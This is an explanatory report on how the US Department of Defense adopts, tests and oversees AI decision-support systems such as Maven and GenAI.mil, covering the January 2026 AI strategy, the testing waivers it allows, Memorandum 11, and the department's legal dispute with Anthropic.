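# The pace of US military AI adoption and the testing and oversight of decision-support systems

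## Decision-support systems and how the US military buys and tests them

The US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War, uses artificial intelligence (AI) to search video and satellite images, sort intelligence and propose targets. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had counted 378 separate uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*.

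Some of these uses involve AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose targets, priorities or plans, while a person makes the decision. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that US commands use to view combined data and manage targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts the possible functions of these systems into describing (flagging relevant information), predicting (such as forecasting enemy movements) and prescribing (nominating a target or recommending a course of action). A system may do one or all of these.

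*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives a longer definition. It describes software that takes in data of all kinds, generates insights for each user, lets users build their own displays, shares one body of knowledge among them, connects to existing military systems, and automates some of the steps that carry out a decision. The last function goes beyond advice. Once an officer has chosen a target, the software can write the order in the correct format and send it to the firing unit, so there are automated steps both before and after the human decision.

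### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun explain that the Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. The US military has had this option since the 1980s.

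If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The risk of harm from decision-support systems therefore depends heavily on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

The International Committee of the Red Cross does not count a decision-support system that feeds a weapon as an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision. American commanders draw a similar line. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026), one of them distinguished "AI supporting the kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, from AI controlling it. But the difference can be small. After talks with Palantir representatives in May 2026, the defence publisher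 Janes reported that users can automate parts of the software behind Maven until a person only approves the target, and the system then completes the link from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. A single tap is enough for the system to count as decision support, but how much judgement it involves depends on what the soldier could see and how long they had. The classification also matters legally under Directive 3000.09, the department's rules on autonomy in weapon systems.

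### The steps of a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out how all the US services choose and attack targets. It predates the AI now in use, so it describes the human procedure to which the software was later added. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, separates deliberate targeting, where staff have time to put a target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where they find the target too late to include it. Planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours of lead time, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Dynamic strikes usually happen within the current 24-hour period.

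A strike begins when a sensor or an analyst detects something that might be a target. Further collection fixes its position and establishes what it is. Doctrine calls the result positive identification and accepts several kinds of evidence for it, including visual recognition and electronic signals. This is the first stage at which AI is used. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how Maven highlights images for intelligence analysts to review. Other software can nominate a person whose daily pattern of life correlates with that of people already under suspicion. A statistical resemblance between two people's movements is much harder for an analyst to check by looking than a missile launcher highlighted in an image.

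The staff must then establish whether forces may attack the target. They keep a continuously updated no-strike list of places that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. Where the risk of misidentification is high, or a site may have both civilian and military uses, the commander can ask intelligence agencies to vet the target, but this is optional and their opinion is not binding. A validation board or similar body then confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Software can compare a location with the no-strike list almost instantly, but it will miss any hospital that is not on the list. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes more ambitious tools for this step, which would recognize protective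 emblems, or track civilians and alert forces to their presence.

Matching the target to a weapon, which the military calls weaponeering, is largely calculation. Staff enter the target's size, shape and hardness along with the altitude, range and angle of the attack, and a model returns the expected effect or the number of weapons needed. Trained and certified personnel also estimate the risk to civilians and their property. Computer models did much of this work before the current wave of AI. Newer products also recommend the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war. Under doctrine, a casualty estimate alone may not settle whether to strike, and when the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

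Legal review runs alongside these steps. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander approves the target. The ICRC holds that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that a computer's output can inform this judgement but not replace it. AI influences the lawyer and the commander indirectly, because software helps to fill and sort the files they review and affects which ones they open first. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), commanders can use Maven, combined with Anthropic's Claude language model, to generate target lists by type and rank them by strategic importance. Maven also helps move strike requests through the chain of command.

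After the attack, analysts assess whether the weapon hit, what it did to the target and what else it damaged, and they may recommend a second strike. AI can also review the damage reports. Defense One (2026) lists battle damage assessment among Maven's components, along with target intelligence and command and control, so one platform can support the work from first detection to final assessment. The ICRC warns that when several decision-support systems feed a single process, an error in one can spread to the others. Later checks are less likely to catch the error if the people making them rely on the same data that misled their colleagues.

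### From requirement to fielding

Before any of these people can use a system, the department has to acquire it. Traditionally, a military service first writes a requirement stating what the system must do, and the department then signs a contract with a company to build it. Two kinds of testing follow.

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification. Operational testing checks whether it works for its mission, with typical users in realistic conditions. For a program that identifies missile launchers, a developmental test might measure how many launchers it finds in a set of labelled images. An operational test would have a headquarters' ordinary staff use the program in bad weather, with camouflaged targets and a jammed data link, and check whether the headquarters finds and strikes the right targets. A program that does very well in the laboratory can still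 fail the operational test, for instance because it raises so many false alarms that analysts stop reading them.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the general rules for operational testing. Testers must use trained operators and a system representative of the one that forces will receive, under the natural conditions and enemy threats it would face. The services' own test agencies run the tests. For programmes on the department's oversight list, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) also analyses the data independently. The largest weapons programmes cannot move beyond low-rate production until the office has sent its findings to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

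A system also needs a security authorization before it can run on the department's networks. An official reviews the cyber risks and formally accepts them. The review covers whether an intruder could get in or steal data, so a system that proposes the wrong targets can still be authorized. The last step is fielding, when the department gives the system to military users for real work.

### The faster routes

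Software changes too quickly for that full sequence, and the department has several shorter routes. Middle-tier acquisition is for buying prototypes and fielding systems with fewer of the usual steps. The urgent route is for immediate operational needs. Programs on the software pathway are meant to deliver an early working version and then update it frequently.

| Route | Intended pace | Operational testing |
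|---|---|---|
| Major capability | No general time limit | Full test plan, with updates for each major decision |
| Middle tier | Completion within five years | Tailored test strategy, which must be ready before the programme formally enters |
| Urgent | Fielding in under two years | Enough testing to inform deployment, with further assessment afterwards |
| Software | First usable version within a year of funding, then new capabilities at least annually | Testers follow the developer's own tests; the scale of further testing depends on how critical the release is |

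None of these routes abolishes operational testing, and a fast route can have a better test policy than a slower one. GAO compared the department's rules with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. It found some of these practices in the software and urgent policies but few in the policies for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most spending on weapon systems. One weakness of the software rules is that the Department of Defense instruction has test agencies take part in the developer's work only "as resources allow".

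The middle tier worries testers most. Staff of the operational test office told GAO, for a June 2026 report, that the services could use this route to avoid some operational testing. GAO reported this as a concern, not as a count of actual cases. The concern matters more as the route is used more, and GAO reported in July 2026 that the department had increased its use of it.

Maven's early development shows why officers like to work quickly. Probasco followed its use in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where developers and soldiers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback. The officer in charge set goals instead of fixed requirements, and regular exercises, some with live fire, served as operational tests. When changing weather degraded an algorithm, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. A single test at the end of a long programme might have caught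 that fault only years later. Still, the soldiers who found it were helping to build the system, and an outside tester has less to measure against when goals change every 90 days than when requirements are fixed in writing.

### The checking offices and the policy since 2017

Several offices share responsibility for AI and its testing. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) makes AI policy, provides services, promotes adoption and issues guidance on how to test AI. The operational test office, which Congress created in 1983, oversees operational testing and reports on it independently. GAO audits the department from outside and can recommend changes but not order them. The department's inspector general audits and investigates from within.

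The policy these offices work under has changed several times in nine years:

- 2017: Deputy Secretary Robert Work sets up the team behind Project Maven, which applies AI to the military's flood of surveillance video.
- 2018: The department issues its first AI strategy. Google withdraws from Maven after protests by its employees, and Palantir later takes over the work.
- February 2020: The department adopts ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.
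- 2022: The CDAO succeeds the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. A plan for "Responsible AI", the department's programme for putting the principles into practice, lists 64 lines of effort.
- November 2023: A new strategy for data and AI replaces that of 2018.
- August 2025: The department places the CDAO, which had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.
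- January 2026: A further strategy gives priority to speed and calls for an "AI first" force.

The department has been slower to issue guidance on who does what. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended that it define the roles of the services and other bodies that work together on AI, and the department agreed. The department then issued two AI strategies, but in August 2026 officials were still coordinating the guidance documents and expected to finish by April 2027.

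Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes the concern that the military may field new weapons faster than the operational test office can check them. The department replies that delay carries the greater risk. For decision-support systems in particular, oversight could fall short at several points. A system may never get onto the oversight list, or its developer may replace the version that testers examined. It may also pass every test and then reach an analyst who has too little time to notice a wrong identification, a problem that hiring more testers would not help much with.

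## The orders and contracts that speed adoption

The department's view that delay is the greater risk became its official AI strategy on 9 January 2026, in a six-page memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Two earlier decisions helped lead to it.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on defence acquisition that directed the department to consider commercial products first, use quicker types of contract and cut its own buying rules. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) traces the January strategy to this order and to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

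The second concerned the CDAO. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, with the stated aim of delivering AI faster by putting its research, engineering and deployment under one official. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the CDAO's predecessor, thought the force would conclude that AI was no longer a priority. But Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office had shed administrative work and could concentrate on delivering tools.

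The history of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, supports Shanahan's view. The unit once reported to the same under secretary, an arrangement that senior officials reportedly said "impeded its influence", and Congress later ordered its director to report directly to the Secretary. The CDAO has not lost influence in the same way, since Hegseth assigned it much of the January strategy. But it is somewhat less independent now that it reports to Under Secretary Emil Michael, whom Hegseth also chose to remove barriers to fielding.

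### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War's (2026) memo to its senior leaders and commanders calls for an "AI-first" force and begins with seven "pace-setting projects".

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for battle management and decision support |
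| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster AI-enabled simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replacing static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration and general use | Commercial AI models for three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration and general use | A method for building AI agents that do office work |

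Agent Network is the closest to targeting, because it covers work from campaign planning to the execution of strikes. Each project has one leader, who reports progress monthly to the Deputy Secretary and Michael. Hegseth gave the teams six months, until 9 July, to hold a first demonstration with the military users who would take over the product. Every service, command and agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the seven.

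Hegseth also required the CDAO to define metrics for deployment speed and cycle time, which go in the monthly reports. The CDAO must also measure each AI system's usage and "mission impact", and the department will base later funding decisions mainly on those two measures. Nobody has to report an error rate, though the CDAO could include one in its definition of mission impact.

The 30-day rule appears under the heading "AI model parity". Hegseth directed the CDAO to agree on a delivery schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion in future purchases. The wording requires the department to be able to deploy a new model within 30 days, but does not forbid it from holding back one that fails a test. This is a little looser than Kane and Chaudhry's reading, which is that the rule requires adoption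 within 30 days. In practice, an office whose superiors rank it by speed has little reason to hold a model back, and a month is a short time to design and run a test.

In the next clause, on "blockers", Hegseth listed data sharing, security authorizations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring as areas where the department must eliminate obstacles. He also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board would remove the obstacles. In a speech three days later, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in these areas as operational risks (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Commanders normally weigh an operational risk against other risks, but in the speech Hegseth mentioned only the risk that a test causes delay, not the risk that an untested system fails.

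In the last major clause, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave the department 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The same passage redefines Responsible AI, which Hegseth described in the speech as truthful AI that the department employs securely and within the law. He also said the days of "equitable AI" were over. "Equitable" was one of the five ethical principles of 2020. Hegseth did not formally repeal the other four, but he ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

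Smaller clauses also promote adoption. An office that refuses a CDAO request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes two companion memos of the same date, one of which made Michael the department's only chief technology officer. The organizations under him include the CDAO and the Test Resource Management Center, so he is now responsible for AI adoption, for removing barriers to it and for part of the department's testing apparatus.

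### How a waiver would travel through the board

Hegseth's memo describes the Barrier Removal Board in one sentence. Michael sets up the board, which works on a monthly cycle and can waive non-statutory requirements, the rules the department made for itself. It can also escalate other obstacles, which Lopez says go to the Deputy Secretary.

Suppose the Agent Network team has built an agent that drafts strike plans, and a headquarters wants to start using it in March. A department instruction requires the team to agree on a test strategy first, and the test agency cannot finish its part until June. The project leader reports the delay and asks the board for relief from the requirement.

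The board would first have to establish the source of the requirement. If it exists only in the department's instruction, the board can waive it, and the headquarters gets the agent in March without the strategy. If Congress wrote it into law, the board has to pass the case up to the Deputy Secretary, who cannot waive the law either but can order the test agency to put this project ahead of others, lend the agency staff, or choose a quicker way to comply. Many requirements combine the two. Federal law requires agencies to protect their information systems, for example, but the department's own procedures set most of the steps for getting a security authorization. The board could remove some of those steps, but not the duty to protect the system.

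The memo omits most of what would determine whether such a waiver is safe. It does not specify who sits on the board, whether the testers can present their case, what evidence a project leader must bring, or whether a waiver expires. It also does not require anyone to tell the headquarters staff that the agent reached them without the usual test.

The board cannot abolish the operational test office, which exists by statute, or exempt the largest weapons programmes from the legal requirement to complete operational testing before full production. Nor can it override the Constitution, the law of war or the President's orders. These limits protect the testing of a new fighter aircraft better than that of a planning agent, because department instructions govern much of software testing. The AI ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons are also department rules, and Hegseth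 named no department rule that the board must leave alone.

### What the board and the projects have produced

The department does not appear to have published a list of the waivers the board has granted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has waived a test requirement for a decision-support system. Kane and Chaudhry credit the department with clearing non-statutory barriers that were "long overdue for removal", but they criticize it for not building the staff, policy and infrastructure to evaluate what it then deployed.

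The military can also shorten a required check instead of waiving it. In October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which speeds up the security accreditation of companies' software. Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the Army will soon use frontier models to make the security testing faster still. If that works, the Army will reduce the wait without dropping the check. Security accreditation suits this approach because much of it involves looking for known kinds of flaw. Testing whether analysts at a headquarters can spot a wrong target still has to be done with the analysts there.

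The department appears to have missed its July deadline for the demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry reported this in August and wrote that the department had made no statement about the state of the projects. Theirs is the only published account, and they could have been unaware of a classified demonstration. Their account fits with what Mapes said in May, when GenAI.mil was already running but the CDAO had only recently invited companies to submit proposals for Swarm Forge. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, a month before the strategy existed, so its launch is little help in judging whether the strategy sped anything up.

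The record on new models is similar. Hegseth announced in January that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil later that month. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT arrived on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The 30-day rule mainly concerns updates to models from existing suppliers, and adding a new supplier is harder. Even so, a seven-month delay to a project that the Secretary had personally announced suggests that contracts, security and integration work still determine the speed of adoption more than the memo's deadlines do.

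### Memorandum 11 and the duty of assurance

On 5 June 2026 Trump extended the policy to the whole national security system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces the Biden administration's 2024 AI memorandum and has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The adoption pillar requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay.

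Assurance requires agencies to test their AI rigorously and ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and follows the law. It also requires them to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly change a system on which the military depends.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, directs no money to it and demands new models within a month. But in the memorandum Trump gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance and to submit standard methods for testing AI. The 30-day rule for models comes from Hegseth's January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's published text. They are right that the memorandum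 directs no money to assurance, although only Congress could have provided it.

A more telling gap is that the memorandum assigns the work to the NSA and gives the operational test office no role. The NSA collects signals intelligence and protects classified systems, and the joint strategy has to set "baseline AI security practices". The test methods could still cover performance in the field, because the memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". But an agency that specializes in intruders and leaks may not think first of a tired analyst who approves a misidentified building as a target. Few outsiders will be able to judge the methods, because they go to White House officials for review and some may be classified.

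EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum gives outsiders no way to enforce it, although that is standard in presidential directives. Its demands on companies are easier to enforce because agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, unless the agencies grant a waiver of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects all four pillars to become contract requirements.

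The memorandum also limits what the Barrier Removal Board can do. The board may waive a particular department test, but the department would still have to satisfy Trump's order for rigorous testing in some other way. How much this limit matters depends on how strictly the department interprets "rigorous" and whether it has the staff to do the work. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026.

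### The case for speed

Hegseth wrote in the January memo that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". Trump added in Memorandum 11 that competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Neither document offers public evidence of how fast those competitors are moving. Hegseth wrote that the United States already has a lead, though it is reasonable to assume that rivals are trying to catch up. How the United States should respond is less obvious, because it depends on what wins the race. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the advantage goes to the military that integrates a technology most widely, which may not be the one that fields the newest version first. On that view, a poorly tested model can slow adoption, since operators who catch it making unexplained mistakes will work around it. A race is a better reason to hire more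 testers and start them earlier than to do without their results.

The second premise is that old tools hold the department back. "The Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old," Hegseth wrote. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that with a private subscription to Anthropic's Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate for office work, but a gap of that size would waste a great deal of time across three million staff. However, the official attributed the gap to GenAI.mil's inability to connect to other software, build agents or work inside an email inbox, and replacing its model every month would fix none of that. Michael made a better argument for keeping up with new models. He said that because the department had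 relied on a single supplier, it would have been stuck if that company had fallen behind.

The third premise is learning by use, meaning that the department should put AI "in operators' hands", collect feedback within days and send out improvements faster than an enemy can adapt. Good evidence for this comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, whose soldiers noticed that changing weather was degrading a Maven algorithm and helped improve it. Kane and Chaudhry also point out that generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so a single test before deployment would go out of date.

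But users can only report the errors they notice. A soldier looking at an image can see that the software has highlighted a tree instead of a tank. If a system wrongly links a person's movements to those of a militia, users may not learn of the error until after a strike has killed someone, if they learn of it at all. The organizers of an exercise can check the system's output because they know where every target is, but nobody has that information in a real operation.

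Another official told Vincent about refusing to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once. The rule was meant to make people learn, and it may well do so, but it also means that usage will rise whether or not the tool is any good. That is a problem because Hegseth wants funding to depend partly on usage.

These premises lead up to the memo's best-known sentence, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues what its developers and users intend. He also compared the two risks without estimating either, and applied his conclusion to every system.

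The comparison looks different for a single decision, such as whether to test a new model before it replaces the current one. Suppose that the test takes *T* weeks and that the new model is worth *B* more per week than the old one. Let *p* be the chance that the test reveals a serious fault, and *H* the harm that the fault would otherwise cause before someone noticed it. Leaving aside the cost of the test itself, the delay is worthwhile if

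*p* × *H* > *B* × *T*

Hegseth is probably right about software that drafts routine letters, where *H* is small, but for software that nominates targets, *H* can include civilian deaths and a weapon wasted on the wrong building. Waiting also sacrifices less than the memo implies, because the old model keeps running during the test and the department gives up only the improvement. In war, if a headquarters under missile attack has no working tool at all, *B* may still be large enough to justify a risky one. The department's claim is plausible for much of GenAI.mil and for some emergencies, but it needs evidence in each case where software helps to choose what to attack.

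### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" soon led to a confrontation with Anthropic, the supplier the department relied on most. Claude had been the first frontier model on classified government networks, through Anthropic's work with Palantir and Amazon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

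On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth publicly ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, describes that label as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. A formal determination followed on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. At the time, Central Command was using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran.

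The department holds that software for defence must be available for every lawful purpose. It argues that a private company should not have a say in which lawful operations the military carries out, and that a commander should not have to wonder whether a tool's restrictions will stop it from working. Anthropic holds that the two uses should stay off limits, and that the department punished it unlawfully for saying so. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, an OpenAI robotics engineer, resigned because domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got", as Fortune (2026) reported.

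Two courts have reached opposite conclusions. Hegseth had used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company had to challenge each in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes Lin's finding that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties" based mainly on the company's criticism of the administration.

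The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the other designation. In April it declined to suspend the measure. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that assessing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility, and that Hegseth had stayed within the law and the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

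On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that the security reasons were a pretext, because the department had announced the penalty on social media before starting any formal process. They also argued that the ruling would let a government punish any contractor that fell out of favour. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because three times since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the Washington designation remains in force.

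Meanwhile the department found other suppliers. On 1 May it increased the number of frontier AI companies authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, by Kane and Chaudhry's count. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved away from Anthropic and that Maven had switched months earlier. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, but gave no measurements. By then the 180-day limit had passed. Changing supplier had taken more than six months, even with an order from senior leadership, and every system that moved needed a check that the new model did the old one's job.

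The episode also complicates the department's argument for speed. Hegseth chose to replace a working model during a war because he found the terms of its use unsatisfactory. The department put control over its suppliers ahead of speed in this case, and the same reasoning could justify a longer test.

### What supplier limits can and cannot do

A company's terms of use can act as a safeguard by letting it refuse or end a contract. They can also bring a disputed use to public attention. Without Anthropic's refusal, there would have been far less public argument about domestic surveillance by AI. A company can also train its model to decline certain requests, which works even when nobody from the company is monitoring how it is used.

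All of these have become weaker. If one company refuses a task, the department can take it to another of its eight suppliers. A company may be unable to see what users do on a classified network, so it has to rely on the customer to respect the contract. Memorandum 11 now tells agencies to ensure that no supplier can switch off or restrict a system the military depends on. Holland & Knight suggests that companies may need separate products for military and civilian customers, in which case the military version could come without the refusals. A company can also change its terms of use, and Anthropic had already relaxed its own for national security work.

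Limits set by a company also raise a democratic objection, because voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something most citizens want. Congress could set the same limits with more authority. An "any lawful use" clause sets no limits beyond the law, so it protects people only where the law is clear, and the department's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful.

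Even if applied in full, Anthropic's limits would have done little to restrict decision-support systems. The company objected to weapons that attack without human intervention. When Claude helped commanders list and rank targets in Maven, a person still approved each strike, so the prohibition did not apply. A contract can prohibit a category of use, but it cannot show that a proposed target is correct or that the officer approving it had time to check.

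## Maven and GenAI.mil: what was fielded and how fast

Two AI platforms have spread widely through the department since 2025. Maven began as a project to search drone video and now supports targeting, largely on classified networks. GenAI.mil gives ordinary staff commercial chatbots for unclassified work. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, cited user counts for both at a conference in September 2026, but people use the two platforms for very different work.

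### How Maven works

The most detailed public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, press reports, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished documents from Palantir, which makes Maven, so parts of it depend on the company's account of its own product.

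Maven starts by collecting data and bringing it together for both analysts and detection software. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents can all matter for a strike. Many sensors use their own data formats, so analysts used to move between disconnected systems and even printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in 2026 that people had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

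Computer-vision models search images and video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. The technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, so some automation is hard to avoid. But the same volume limits what an analyst can check. An analyst who looks inside the boxes will catch a tractor mislabelled as a missile launcher, but may never look at the part of the image where the software missed a launcher and drew no box.

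Detections appear on one map with other data, including the positions of friendly forces. Users can add or hide types of data, and what they see depends on their role and clearance. Analysts use the map to compare sources, and commanders use it to follow the battle. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said at a public demonstration in March 2026 that staff had previously needed eight or nine systems for this.

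Users build a list of candidate targets from the map. The trade publication DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how Stanley registered a detection with three mouse clicks and moved it into a workflow. Targeting staff keep or dismiss each entry there and send strike requests up the chain of command.

Accounts differ on how much software shapes target lists. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in June 2026 that the lists are developed "independent of AI" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). He said that a group of specialists selects the targets and that AI can then suggest when to strike them, given the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. The Arms Control Association, by contrast, described commanders using Maven with Claude to generate and rank target lists. Michael may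 have meant only the lists that staff prepare before an operation. But "independent of AI" cannot describe everything Maven does, because in the department's own demonstrations a user picks a target that the software detected and orders a strike on it.

An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could attack a target. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. None of these criteria measures whether the target was identified correctly, so the algorithm lists options for a misidentified building just as it does for a real command post.

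Language models came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Michael said in September 2026 that Maven had since switched to other suppliers. CSIS lists three tools that use this layer:

- Maven Threads analyses documents that a user uploads.
- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to the organization's own information.
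- Maven Logic lets people build functions that use a language model without writing code.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Analysts and planners act on the text these models produce, which is harder to check than a yellow box that an analyst can compare with the image underneath. To check a paragraph about what an enemy commander intends, an analyst might have to go back through the thousands of detections behind it.

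### From 20,000 users to 100,000

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September. Mazol linked the latest increase to the war with Iran, but the number was growing at least as fast before the war. It grew to two and a half times its size in the eight months to January, then doubled in the next eight. Palantir's claim that users double every six months fits the first period well and slightly overstates growth in the second. None of these figures separates daily users from people who rarely log in.

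In May 2024 the department signed a five-year agreement with Palantir worth up to $480 million. A year later it raised that ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, though actual spending can be well below the ceiling. For the 2027 fiscal year alone, the department asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven.

The 2024 contract initially covered Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation Command, five of the 11 combatant commands that run US operations by region or function. By September 2026 all 11 used Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. NATO allies also use it.

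The Marine Corps went further and opened accounts to all personnel in the units it listed, on whichever networks they may use. The licence took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Corps did not disclose the licence's value. It told commands to appoint someone to lead the rollout and said that an updated implementation plan would follow separately, so the accounts became available before the plan. In November the Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security, included Maven in its modernization plans (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

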